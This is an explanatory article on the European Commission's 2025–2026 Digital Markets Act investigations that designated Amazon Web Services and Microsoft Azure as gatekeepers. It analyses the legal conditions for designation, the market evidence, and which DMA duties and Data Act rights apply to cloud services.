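# The EU's Digital Markets Act investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

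## The law, the three investigations and where they stand

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the European Union's law for very large digital platforms. Once the European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, a fixed list of duties and bans applies to that service. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three market investigations, the DMA's procedure for gathering evidence, into cloud computing. In the first two, it examined whether to designate Amazon as a gatekeeper for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft for Azure, although neither service has the user numbers that normally lead to designation. In the third, it is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services.

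The first two investigations have ended in designation. According to *欧盟依据数字竞争规则将重点审查微软和亚马逊的云业务* (2026), an 8 December brief from the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇), AWS and Azure now fall under the DMA and the two companies have six months to comply. The one-paragraph brief doesn't include the date of the decision or the Commission's reasoning, so the fullest official account of the grounds for designation is still the Commission's summary of the preliminary findings it sent to both companies in June 2026.

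### What cloud computing is

Cloud computing means renting computing power over the internet instead of owning the machines. A retailer that once bought servers for its busiest week of the year can now rent them for that week and pay for what it uses. More than half of EU businesses rely on cloud services, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

The industry divides these services into layers. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the bottom layer, provides storage, networking and virtual machines, each of which is a slice of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. The customer installs and maintains everything that runs on it. In the next layer, platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the databases, the tools for building and deploying programs and, increasingly, ready-made AI models that a customer's software can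 use. PaaS saves customers a lot of work, but it also tends to make leaving harder, since a program written for one provider's database may need rewriting before it works with another's. Economists and regulators call such obstacles to leaving, whether technical, contractual or financial, "lock-in".

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers, often called hyperscalers. All three sell both layers from data centres around the world. The DMA's definition of cloud computing, taken from an earlier EU cybersecurity directive, covers both layers because it includes any digital service that gives access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources.

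### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

Under ordinary competition law, an authority acts after the suspected abuse. It has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove that the company abused its position, which can take most of a decade. Under the DMA, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, the Commission first decides whether to designate the company as a gatekeeper. The duties then apply without proof of abuse, so most of the legal dispute takes place at the designation stage.

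The Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper only for a "core platform service". The DMA lists ten kinds: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Before the cloud decisions, seven companies were gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Cloud computing was on the list from the beginning, but the Commission had never designated anyone for it. AWS and Azure are the first cases, as 葉 (2026) noted in June in the Taiwanese news report *歐盟擬將 AWS、Azure 列為守門人 數位市場法案劍指高額雲端資料傳輸費*.

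A company must meet all three conditions in Article 3(1) to be a gatekeeper. Article 3(2) sets numerical thresholds for each condition, and a company that reaches them all is presumed to be a gatekeeper.

| Condition in Article 3(1) | Figures in Article 3(2) that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
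| The service is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| The company has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one in the near future | The user figures of the second condition in each of the last three financial years |

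The threshold in the first row applies to the company as a whole, and Amazon and Microsoft easily meet it. Their cloud services fall short of the user numbers needed for the presumption, partly because the DMA's annex defines an active end user of a cloud service as, roughly, someone who engages with the provider's cloud services in return for some form of payment. On a natural reading, that excludes most people who merely open a website or app running on AWS.

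The Commission can designate a company that falls below the thresholds and can decline to designate one that meets them. A company that meets them must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. In its notification, the company can argue that it still fails the underlying conditions. Such arguments have succeeded. In 2025 companies notified several services that met the thresholds, and the Commission concluded that they were not important gateways.

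Article 3(8) covers companies that fall below the quantitative thresholds, and the Commission used it to investigate AWS and Azure. Under this provision the Commission cannot rely on a presumption, so it has to open a market investigation and show with evidence that each of the three conditions holds. The article lists factors for the Commission to consider: the company's size, the number of business and end users, network effects, advantages from data, economies of scale and scope, lock-in and switching costs, and whether the company is a conglomerate or controls several stages of supply. The Commission used the same provision in April 2024 to designate Apple for iPadOS, the iPad's operating system.

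The Commission had already designated both companies as gatekeepers in September 2023, Amazon for its marketplace and advertising business and Microsoft for Windows and LinkedIn. But the DMA's main duties apply to the services named in the Commission's decision, so Amazon's duties towards marketplace sellers did not cover AWS customers. The cloud cases concern one more service from each company. The Commission can cite the earlier designations as proof of the first condition, which leaves the question of whether AWS and Azure are important gateways with an entrenched and durable position.

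### From the opening to the preliminary findings

In its opening notice, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), the European Commission called cloud computing the backbone of many digital services and crucial for the development of AI, and said a fair and open market mattered for innovation, trust and Europe's "strategic autonomy". 葉 gives a more immediate trigger, two failures in the previous month: an AWS outage on 20 October 2025 that affected at least 113 services, and an Azure outage on 29 October that disrupted Heathrow Airport, among others. The timing fits, but the Commission's stated grounds are about competition, and an outage alone would not satisfy any of the three conditions.

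The Commission has run all three investigations in a joint team with the Dutch competition authority, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which published a study of the cloud market in 2022.

Early reactions were divided. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, supported the investigations and wanted an end to tactics that shut out rivals, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, saw the concentration of cloud services in a few American companies as a fundamental weakness in the economy. Amazon, as 葉 reported, argued that applying the DMA to the cloud would create legal uncertainty because a cloud provider does not connect business users with end users in the way the law requires. Microsoft said that Azure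 faced strong competition and promised to cooperate. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, warned that treating every successful cloud provider as a gatekeeper could stifle innovation and leave European businesses with less choice.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that, in its preliminary view, it should designate them. Its press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), follows the three conditions fairly closely. For significant impact, the Commission relied on the existing designations. For the gateway condition, it cited the services' turnover, operating capacity and investment, and said the last two "seem to have significantly outpaced those of competitors". It also cited "vast and entrenched user bases", lock-in, high switching costs and a large surrounding ecosystem,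 and added that the companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud provider. For the entrenched and durable position, it pointed to AWS's and Azure's lead over many years.

The release contains no figures, such as market shares, user counts or an estimate of what switching costs a typical customer. That is normal for a press release, and Amazon and Microsoft could examine the documents in the Commission's file, but without figures outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. Most of the stated grounds concern the services' size and how hard it is for customers to leave. They are less informative about how a business reaches its customers through AWS or Azure, which is the subject of the gateway condition.

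InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), a Ukrainian report that drew on Bloomberg's coverage, says that both companies objected at once. AWS warned that the new rules threatened investment and innovation in Europe. Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Alphabet's cloud business, meaning Google Cloud and the Gemini AI models, and said that this harmed fair competition. AWS's reply is an argument against applying these rules to the cloud, whereas Microsoft's complaint would be much weaker if the Commission included Google too.

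### Deadlines and the final decision

Under Article 17, the Commission "shall endeavour" to send its preliminary findings within six months of opening an investigation of this kind, and to conclude within twelve. These are targets, so the Commission does not have to decide by November 2026, as some commentary assumed. Nothing in the article ends an investigation that overruns them or gives the company a right to escape designation. IBTimes UK correctly wrote, soon after the opening, that the Commission "hopes" to finish within a year.

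The Commission narrowly missed both targets. The six months from the opening ended on 18 May 2026, and the preliminary findings came about five weeks later. The companies could then study the file and reply in writing, which 葉 expected to take about eight to twelve weeks. By early autumn a decision was in draft. On 2 October, Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate both services in November.

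November passed without an announcement. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, cited a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources expected designation, but stressed that the Commission had confirmed nothing. Two days later, about three weeks after the twelve-month mark, Gelonghui reported that the services were under the DMA.

In their responses to the decision, reported by 格隆汇, the companies restated their earlier positions more sharply. AWS said the decision was factually and legally wrong. Microsoft said it could distort competition because regulators had overlooked the growing strength of Google Cloud.

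The third investigation's final report is due 18 months after the opening, according to IBTimes UK, which would be around 18 May 2027. The report may lead to changes in the DMA's duties for cloud services. If the designations date from early December, the six months to comply end in early June. Amazon and Microsoft may therefore have to finish adapting their services to the current rules within weeks of learning whether the Commission wants to change them.

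### What follows designation

Within the six months, Amazon and Microsoft must make AWS and Azure comply fully with the DMA's duties and report to the Commission on how they did so. The Commission can then open proceedings if it thinks the measures are inadequate.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year for a breach. The ceiling rises to 20% if the gatekeeper repeats the same or a similar breach, for the same service, within eight years of an earlier finding against it. Both limits are based on the whole company's turnover, not just its cloud revenue. Amazon's 2024 sales were about $638 billion, roughly a sixth of which came from AWS, and 10% of the total would be close to $64 billion.

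Actual fines have been far below such sums. InternetUA cites the two best-known DMA penalties, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to obey a decision. If it finds at least three breaches within eight years, it can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance, which may end in an order to sell part of a business or a temporary ban on acquisitions in the services concerned.

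Amazon and Microsoft can each ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, to annul a designation. They must file within two months and ten days of being notified of the decision. The court's ruling can be appealed to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Bringing a case does not pause the six-month compliance period. To pause it, a company needs a separate court order and must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sought both annulment and suspension after its designation in 2023. In February 2024 the General Court's president refused to suspend the decision, and in July the court dismissed the main case.

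## Whether AWS and Azure meet the legal test for a gatekeeper

The General Court could annul either designation if the Commission failed to prove any of the three conditions. The companies' significant impact on the EU's internal market is hardly disputed, given their earlier designations, so the arguments are about whether the services meet the gateway condition and whether the companies' position is entrenched and durable.

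### Whom the DMA counts as a cloud user

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines business users and end users broadly. A business user is a person or company that uses a core platform service commercially to provide goods or services to end users. An end user is anyone else who uses the service.

The annex's counting rules for the cloud are much narrower. End users count only if they use the provider's own cloud services in return for some kind of payment, and business users only if they provide a cloud computing service that runs on the provider's infrastructure.

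Suppose a bank with five million customers runs its mobile app on AWS. When a customer checks her balance, AWS's servers process the request, but her contract is with the bank and she has no dealings with AWS. The annex therefore doesn't count the bank's customers as active end users of AWS, whereas it counts every shopper who searches or scrolls on Amazon's marketplace. The bank fits the general definition of a business user, because it uses AWS to serve its customers. But a banking app is probably not a cloud computing service, so the bank seems to fall outside the annex's count of business users. If the bank also runs its own payroll on AWS, it can count as an end user, so it may add one user to AWS's total despite having five million customers.

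Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, points out that this gap grows as more people use the cloud through other companies' software. He also notes that a provider that drove independent software makers off its infrastructure would have fewer business users and so, perversely, would look less like a gatekeeper.

The annex's method for counting users is mainly for the presumption, which the Commission cannot use here, but the annex also describes the method as relevant to "any broader assessment under Article 3(8)". The Commission can therefore look beyond the user count, but it has to explain who the end users are and how businesses reach them through AWS or Azure.

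### A channel to customers or an input

The simplest argument for the Commission is that the EU's legislators put cloud computing on the list of core platform services. They explained why in recital 14, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law's binding articles. They wrote that each of the ten kinds of service on the list has "the capacity to affect" many end users and businesses. A cloud provider can affect a bank's customers without having a contract with them. If indirect users never mattered, it would be hard to see how the gateway condition could ever apply to cloud infrastructure.

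In *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a brief against the designations, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) agrees that cloud services are eligible, but not that AWS and Azure meet the conditions. Other recitals support that distinction. According to recital 15, a service's place on the list of core platform services does not by itself give rise to serious concern, and recital 13 describes the services that typically cause problems as ones that "mostly directly intermediate" between business users and end users.

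ICLE's main objection is that AWS is an input into a business's product, not a channel to its customers. Businesses also depend on electricity, office space and payroll software, but a power company is not a gateway between a shop and its customers. ICLE therefore splits the condition into two requirements, that a service be a gateway and that the gateway be important. The turnover, capacity and investment that the Commission cited in June can show importance, but not that businesses reach customers through the service. Amazon has published nearly the same argument, as ICLE acknowledges in a footnote.

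The objection that cloud services are not gateways to customers is strong. A clothes seller who quits a marketplace loses access to the shoppers there, whereas a bank that moves its app from AWS to another provider keeps its customers, most of whom never notice. The move may be slow and expensive, but the difficulty of changing suppliers has more to do with entrenchment than with access to an audience. An AWS outage can cut the bank off from its customers, but a power cut can do the same, so this dependence alone does not make AWS a gateway.

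Manganelli supports applying the DMA to the cloud but agrees with ICLE about the infrastructure layer. In his view, lock-in, economies of scale and the other factors in Article 3(8) show how important an existing gateway is, but they cannot create one where there is no intermediary. He proposes two other ways to identify the gateway.

One way independent companies reach buyers through AWS and Azure is by selling software in the providers' cloud marketplaces. Each provider also has a similar service for AI models (Amazon Bedrock and Azure AI Foundry). In both cases, the provider also supplies the infrastructure under these companies' products and sells competing products of its own. Manganelli calls this combination of roles "integrated intermediation".

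Evidence about AWS Marketplace may not count as evidence about the servers and databases that AWS rents out. Manganelli thinks the most straightforward legal route may be to designate the marketplaces as online intermediation services, which the DMA lists as a different category from cloud computing. When counting users, the DMA's annex treats services in different categories as distinct, even if a company offers them together. It is also uncertain whether the marketplaces fit the intermediation category, because Manganelli describes it as covering sales to consumers and the marketplaces' buyers are still largely companies.

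Manganelli's other route, "indirect ecosystem capture", would count everyone who enters a provider's cloud through that provider's own software as part of the relevant group of end users. A company that adopts Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of office programs, will probably end up using Azure without consciously choosing it, much as someone who buys a phone gets the operating system that comes with it.

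This fits Microsoft much better than Amazon, which has no office software of comparable reach. It also leaves out the bank's customers, who came to AWS because of the bank, not because of any Amazon product. Even for Microsoft, having many people on Azure would not show that other businesses depend on Azure to reach them.

The Commission could argue more directly that the bank's customers are themselves end users of AWS. The general definition of an end user does not require payment or a contract, and Manganelli, in discussing remedies, reads it as including people who use a cloud service through another company's product. On that reading, AWS stands between the bank, as a business user, and its customers, as end users. A court would still have to decide whether standing between them in a technical sense is enough.

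### What the earlier decisions suggest

The only earlier designation under Article 3(8) was iPadOS. According to ICLE, Apple had about eleven times the required number of business users, and its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to increase. App developers reach iPad owners through iPadOS much as sellers reach shoppers through a marketplace. The decision shows that the Commission can designate a service that misses a threshold, but iPadOS was clearly an intermediary, while it is in doubt whether AWS and Azure are.

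The Commission has also declined to designate services with very large audiences. In 2023 it accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com were not important gateways, although both had more users than the thresholds require, and in 2024 it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and the social network X. ICLE infers that size alone cannot satisfy the condition, which seems right. If tens of millions of users do not make Gmail a gateway, revenue and data-centre capacity should not be enough to make Azure one. However, all four services connect users directly with one another, so these decisions do not establish whether a service that end users never see can be a gateway.

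The closest guidance from a court is the judgment against ByteDance over TikTok (General Court, 2024). In a passage quoted by ICLE, the judges held that it is enough for a service to be "an important channel" for businesses to reach their users, even if it is not the only one, when businesses can use it only with an account.

Both sides can use this passage. If someone objects that the bank could have chosen Google Cloud, the Commission can answer that alternatives do not defeat a gateway finding. The bank also needs an account to use AWS. But the judges were describing a channel to an audience, and TikTok's audience is on TikTok. The passage does not extend the idea to a supplier whose business customers bring their own audience.

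The burden of proof was different too, because TikTok met the thresholds. ByteDance therefore had to cast serious doubt on a presumption, whereas for AWS and Azure the Commission has to prove the condition itself. ByteDance appealed the judgment to the Court of Justice on 26 September 2024, according to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and the appeal was still pending when ICLE wrote its brief in 2026.

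The gateway condition is the weakest part of the Commission's case, judging by the reasons published so far. The full decisions may strengthen it, for example with evidence on the marketplaces or a detailed theory of indirect end users.

### Whether their position is entrenched and durable

The third condition concerns how well rivals can challenge the two companies over time. According to ICLE's account of the ByteDance judgment, the court asks how stable a company's position has been and whether its "contestability" is limited, meaning that competitors have no real chance of eroding it. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance. That matters in the cloud because, as Manganelli observes, a few large companies share the market and none is dominant on its own under ordinary competition law.

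The figures on market share cover different areas and different groups of companies, and people often mix them up. ICLE gives the worldwide, EU and British figures below, and Manganelli gives the European one.

| Area | Companies | Share of cloud infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, first quarter of 2026 | AWS, Microsoft and Google, each separately | 28%, 21% and 14% |
| European Union | AWS and Azure together | More than 50% |
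| Europe | AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together | About 70% of IaaS revenue |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | AWS and Microsoft together | 70–80% |

The 70% share for Europe includes Google Cloud, so it doesn't measure the two designated services alone. None of the European figures gives a separate share for AWS or Azure, although the DMA requires the European Commission to assess each service individually. ICLE rightly notes that a combined share adds together two companies that compete with each other. The Commission said in June that AWS is the largest cloud service in the EU and Azure the second largest, but it gave no percentages.

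ICLE argues against entrenchment first by pointing to changes in these shares. AWS had about 32% of the world market in 2021, so it has lost four percentage points in roughly five years, while Microsoft and Google have gained ground. This is real competition, but the decline is slow and AWS is still first. Market revenue also rose by 35% in a year, to $129 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so AWS could lose share and still grow quickly. Azure's share has risen, which hardly suggests that rivals are eroding its position.

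The ByteDance case helps the Commission on this point. ByteDance had argued that TikTok was a challenger. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance’s action dismissed by the CJEU*, the court accepted that this was true in 2018, but found that TikTok had quickly consolidated its position and then strengthened it, even after Meta and Alphabet launched competing video services. Strong new competition therefore does not rule out an entrenched position if the company keeps its place.

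ICLE next cites prices, though much of this evidence is old. The economists David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel built price indexes that adjust for quality improvements and found that AWS's prices for computing, databases and storage fell rapidly between 2009 and 2016. The decline was faster after 2014, by which time Microsoft and Google had become serious competitors. List prices for storage fell by more than 80% in the early 2010s. ICLE concedes that the nominal prices of some services have changed little since the middle of that decade. It replies that quality has improved and that large customers negotiate steep discounts, which is plausible, but it offers no comparable index for recent years. The price record shows that AWS once faced strong pressure, but it is poor evidence about 2026.

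Many companies also use more than one provider. In a 2026 survey of 753 people responsible for cloud decisions, the software company Flexera found that 83% had some or significant workloads (programs or tasks, together with the computing they need) on AWS and 79% on Azure, so at least 62% must use both. ICLE argues that customers with two providers can easily give the next workload to whichever makes the better offer, and that this holds down prices for everyone.

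That may well be true of new workloads, but a company that keeps its sales records on AWS and its email on Azure cannot necessarily move either one. ICLE reports that the British regulators gave the same warning. Competition for new work protects existing customers only if the provider cannot charge them more than it charges newcomers. The survey also shows that the two largest services, AWS and Azure, are widely used together, which is better evidence that they compete with each other than that a smaller rival could displace either.

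ICLE's argument about switching costs has a similar weakness. ICLE cites the economic theory that companies compete hard for customers they expect to lock in later, and it treats free credits and committed-spend discounts as signs of such competition. The theory is usually nicknamed "bargains-then-ripoffs", and the second half describes the kind of dependence that worries the Commission. ICLE also notes that the three largest providers removed or sharply cut egress fees for departing customers in 2024. That makes it cheaper to take data out but doesn't reduce the cost of rewriting software. The number of customers who leave each year would be a more direct test, but ICLE doesn't provide it.

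### The British investigation

The most thorough inquiry into these questions took place in the United Kingdom. In 2023 the communications regulator, Ofcom, referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), after finding that providers competed strongly for new customers but that existing customers faced obstacles to switching. In July 2025, as ICLE recounts, an independent CMA inquiry group concluded that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power, protected by high barriers to entry. It also found that obstacles to switching and Microsoft's software licensing harmed competition.

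The group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating both companies for "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper status. In March 2026 the board instead accepted voluntary commitments on egress fees and on making different clouds work together, which included extending the EU's switching standards to British customers. The CMA cannot enforce these commitments, and it planned to review progress after six months. The CMA also opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software, which covers the licensing complaints. Smaller providers objected, and some competition lawyers found the board's reasons for departing from the recommendation unconvincing. The board did not rule out a later cloud investigation.

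ICLE treats this outcome as a reason for the EU to hold back, but the CMA board's choice of remedy does not undo the inquiry group's finding of market power. The Commission also has less freedom than the board had. Under Article 3(8), it "shall designate" a company that meets the three conditions, so it cannot find that all three are met and then accept promises instead.

The finding is good evidence of entrenchment because the inquiry group reached it for each company separately. It applies only partly to the EU, since the two companies' combined share appears to be higher in Britain and the group did not assess whether AWS or Azure is a gateway to end users. Still, the finding and the companies' long hold on the top two places make the third condition considerably easier to defend than the second. Even Manganelli, who doubts that cloud infrastructure is a gateway, considers the third condition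 clearly met.

### The omission of Google Cloud

Microsoft has complained since June that the Commission left out Google Cloud. The Commission's June announcement does not mention Google's service. The Commission probably left it out because Google ranks third, though the DMA has no rule that separates second place from third. Google's 14% worldwide share is as far behind Microsoft's 21% as Microsoft's is behind AWS's.

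ICLE bases a legal argument on the EU principle of equal treatment, which bars an institution from treating comparable situations differently without an objective reason. The General Court rejected an equal-treatment claim from ByteDance because designation is mandatory for a service that meets the thresholds, and a company cannot escape it by pointing to how the Commission treated another company. ICLE contends that this reasoning does not apply to services below the thresholds, because the Commission chooses which of those to investigate. ICLE argues that if the Commission has no better reason than size for choosing Microsoft and not Google, it is applying an unpublished, lower threshold.

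The argument has some force against the choice of targets, but less against the designations. The Commission has discretion mostly over whether to open an investigation. Once it finds that a service meets all three conditions, designation is mandatory under Article 3(8), as it is above the thresholds. If Azure meets them, the natural remedy for unequal treatment would be to investigate Google as well, which the Commission could still do. Alphabet is already a gatekeeper for other services, and the DMA requires the Commission to review each gatekeeper's list of services at least every three years.

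Google's growth may help Microsoft more as evidence about the market. A third provider that keeps gaining customers is a reason to think rivals can challenge Azure. Microsoft can argue this under the third condition without showing that the Commission treated it unfairly.

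## What designation would require, and whether those rules fit cloud services

Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must normally follow the same full list of rules for each service named in its designation decision. The list consists of 21 paragraphs of duties and bans in Articles 5 and 6, plus a set for messaging services in Article 7. The European Commission can choose a shorter list only for a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but foreseeably will. In June it took the provisional view that Amazon and Microsoft already have entrenched positions, so AWS and Azure would probably face the full list.

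In practice the list is much shorter for a cloud provider, because many paragraphs apply only to other services, such as search engines or operating systems. The table sorts the duties that matter most to the cloud debate, based on the regulation's wording.

| Duty or ban | Does it reach AWS and Azure? |
|---|---|
| No requirement to use the gatekeeper's login, browser engine or payment service (5(7)) | Yes, for products that businesses offer through the cloud |
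| No requirement to sign up for another core platform service (5(8)) | Yes, if the other service is designated or meets the user thresholds |
| No use of business users' non-public data to compete with them (6(2)) | Yes |
| No favouring of the gatekeeper's own products in rankings (6(5)) | No |
| No obstacles to switching between apps and services (6(6)) | Yes, for software used through the cloud |
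| Interoperability with operating systems and virtual assistants (6(7)) | Doubtful |
| Free data portability and access (6(9) and 6(10)) | Yes |
| Fair general conditions of access (6(12)) | No, only app stores, search engines and social networks |
| No disproportionate conditions for ending a service (6(13)) | Yes |
| Interoperability between messaging services (7) | No |

### The duties that reach the cloud

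Article 6(2), which restricts how a gatekeeper uses its business users' data, fits cloud services best. For example, a small company might sell a database program that runs on AWS. Amazon sells databases too, and its records could show how quickly the rival product is growing. If AWS were designated, Amazon could not use those records, or data generated by the small company's customers, to compete with it. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach, because both the records and the decisions about new products are inside Amazon.

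Articles 6(9) and 6(10) give end users and business users, respectively, free, continuous and real-time access to their data. A bank could therefore rely on 6(10) for the mobile app it runs on AWS and on 6(9) for its payroll. But getting the data out is often the easier part of leaving, and neither provision obliges AWS to make a program written for an AWS database run anywhere else.

The wording of Article 6(10) suits marketplaces better than clouds. It allows a gatekeeper to give a business personal data about end users only if those users consent. That makes sense when a seller asks Amazon for details about shoppers. But a bank that hosts its app on AWS already controls its customers' records, and read literally, the rule would require the customers' consent before the bank could retrieve them. The Commission is unlikely to insist on that, and Article 8 allows it to specify how a particular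 gatekeeper must carry out an Article 6 duty.

The legal basis of designation also affects who benefits. If the Commission designated AWS on the ground that the customers of a bank that uses AWS are themselves end users of AWS, those customers might have a right to obtain their data directly from AWS, although AWS has no dealings with them.

The tying bans are narrow. Article 5(8) would bar Microsoft from requiring a LinkedIn account to use Azure, because LinkedIn is a designated service. It would not stop Microsoft from bundling two tools within Azure, or from tying Azure to a product that is not a core platform service.

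Article 6(6) concerns switching between the apps and services that people reach through the gatekeeper's service. It would prevent Microsoft from obstructing an Azure customer who wanted to use another company's database on Azure, but it doesn't cover moving the customer's whole system to Google Cloud. Article 6(13) is more useful for that kind of move because it bans disproportionate general conditions for ending a service. It may not cover committed-spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a minimum amount in return for discounts, because large customers often negotiate these individually.

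Article 6(5) of the DMA bans gatekeepers from favouring their own products in rankings. The DMA's definition of ranking covers marketplaces, social networks, video platforms, virtual assistants and search engines, but not cloud services, so the ban is narrower than Stan described in October. It would cover Amazon's ranking of software in AWS Marketplace if the Commission designated the marketplace as an intermediation service, the route that Manganelli considers most straightforward.

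### Whether designation brings interoperability

The DMA's current duties would not make the big clouds work with rival clouds, although many news reports said that designation would do so. Stan (2026), in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, wrote that "interoperability and lock-in curbs follow". Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* listed "mandatory interoperability" among the rules the Commission could enforce.

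Interoperability between clouds would mean, for example, that a program written for Amazon's tools also worked with Microsoft's. Some interoperability exists without any legal duty. Tyagi's *Cloud sovereignty and contestability* explains that developers can put a program in a container, a standardised package that different providers' infrastructure can run. Google promoted a common standard, Kubernetes, which helped it enter a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. A container helps less when the program inside it depends on one provider's database.

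Article 7, the DMA's strongest interoperability rule, applies only to messaging services and sets a timetable for making text messages, group chats and calls interoperable. The first sentence of Article 6(7) covers features that a gatekeeper controls through its operating system or virtual assistant. The second is broader and applies to companies whose services are "provided together with, or in support of" core platform services. The gatekeeper must give them free interoperability with the same "operating system, hardware or software features" that it uses when it provides such services itself.

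A company that sells backup software to Azure customers could argue that it is therefore entitled to the same access as Microsoft's own backup service. Microsoft could reply that "the same" features are those listed in the rule's first sentence, which a cloud does not have. Even if the backup company won, it would only get better access to Azure, and Azure and AWS would still have no duty to work with each other.

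Zoboli (2026), in *The DMA meets the cloud*, a policy paper for Spain's IE University, calls the lack of a duty to make clouds interoperate the most notable gap in the rules. Press claims about moving data are better supported. The Dutch regulator ACM, which worked on the investigations, gave switching and data portability as examples of gatekeepers' duties to users, but not interoperability between clouds.

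### What the third investigation could change

The Commission is examining this gap in its third investigation, under Article 19. When the investigation opened, EUbusiness reported that it would cover obstacles to interoperability between cloud services. ICLE also lists restricted access to data, tying and bundling, and unbalanced contract terms as concerns.

The Commission scheduled roundtables for 1 July 2026 with experts who had already contributed to the investigation. The themes were interoperability and other technical features, the financial conditions for buying cloud services, and other contract terms (European Commission, *Roundtables*, 2026). The Commission also planned parallel talks with all seven gatekeepers, including Google.

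Egress fees and committed-spend discounts would both fit the financial theme. In a 2025 note to the OECD, the EU had already said that incentives to use more of one provider's services discourage customers from using several providers.

The final report, due by May 2027, may come with a draft delegated act, which the Commission can use to adjust a law's details within set limits. Under Article 12, the Commission could extend a duty from some core platform services to others. It could apply the fair-access rule in Article 6(12) to clouds, or give companies the same access to cloud features that Article 6(7) gives them to operating system features. It could also use Article 12 to extend the tying ban in Article 5(8) from ties between core platform services to ties between a core platform service and the gatekeeper's other products.

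A delegated act must address practices that limit contestability or are unfair in the same way as the practices that Articles 5 and 6 address. Zoboli points out that the Commission said the third investigation concerns practices that limit "competitiveness", whereas the DMA's term is "contestability". If a delegated act rested on Europe's competitiveness alone, Amazon and Microsoft would have good grounds to challenge it.

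The Commission also cannot apply Article 7 to the cloud in this way, since it may adjust only the details of the messaging rules. A general duty to make rival clouds work together, or an entirely new kind of duty, would therefore probably require the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to amend the DMA. An amendment could also remove cloud computing from the DMA's list, although Zoboli notes that the Commission would then have to concede that including it had been at least partly a misjudgment.

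According to ICLE, the Commission's first review of the DMA, published on 28 April 2026, concluded that the law did not need amending and cited the cloud investigations as evidence that its "future-proofing tools" were working. ICLE reasonably objects that an unfinished investigation cannot prove that the tools work. Zoboli reports that the review found the DMA fit for purpose overall but identified cloud computing as needing further assessment. If the 2027 report recommends new legislation, the Commission will have to revise the conclusion it reached in 2026.

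### What the Data Act already provides

The Data Act (Regulation (EU) 2023/2854) already gives rights to customers who want to leave AWS or Azure. It covers every provider of "data processing services", which include cloud computing, whatever the provider's size. National authorities enforce it, whereas the Commission enforces the DMA.

The provider must first remove commercial, technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching. The transition should normally take no more than 30 days. For infrastructure, the provider must help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", meaning broadly comparable results on the new service. For platform tools and finished software, it must publish open interfaces and follow common standards once these exist. In July 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop such standards, but Zoboli describes the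 completion date as uncertain.

The Data Act also phases out egress fees for customers who switch. Since January 2024 providers have been allowed to charge only the direct costs of a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all. The ban takes effect several months before the DMA's duties could bind AWS and Azure.

A company that uses two providers and copies data between them every day is not switching, so it may still have to pay. The DMA's right to free and continuous data portability could help such a company, and this may be one of the more valuable effects of the existing duties.

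The Data Act's effect so far is unclear. Zoboli credits it with prompting the free switching programmes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google introduced. ICLE is less sure, because the companies offer the programmes worldwide and competition may also have played a part. The British regulator found that few customers had used the programmes and that the providers could withdraw them. The low uptake suggests that egress fees were not the main obstacle to switching.

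According to Zoboli, the Data Act addresses the costs of a particular switch but leaves largely in place a customer's deeper dependence on one provider's tools and on staff trained to use them.

### Microsoft's licence terms

Neither law specifically addresses the price of software licences. Many companies use Windows Server, Microsoft's operating system for servers, and SQL Server, its database program. Microsoft's licensing terms make both considerably more expensive to run on rival clouds than on Azure. ICLE, which opposes the designations, calls this the concern best supported by the evidence. A company with a lot of Microsoft software could move from Azure to AWS without paying an egress fee, but then pay more for that software for as long as it stayed there.

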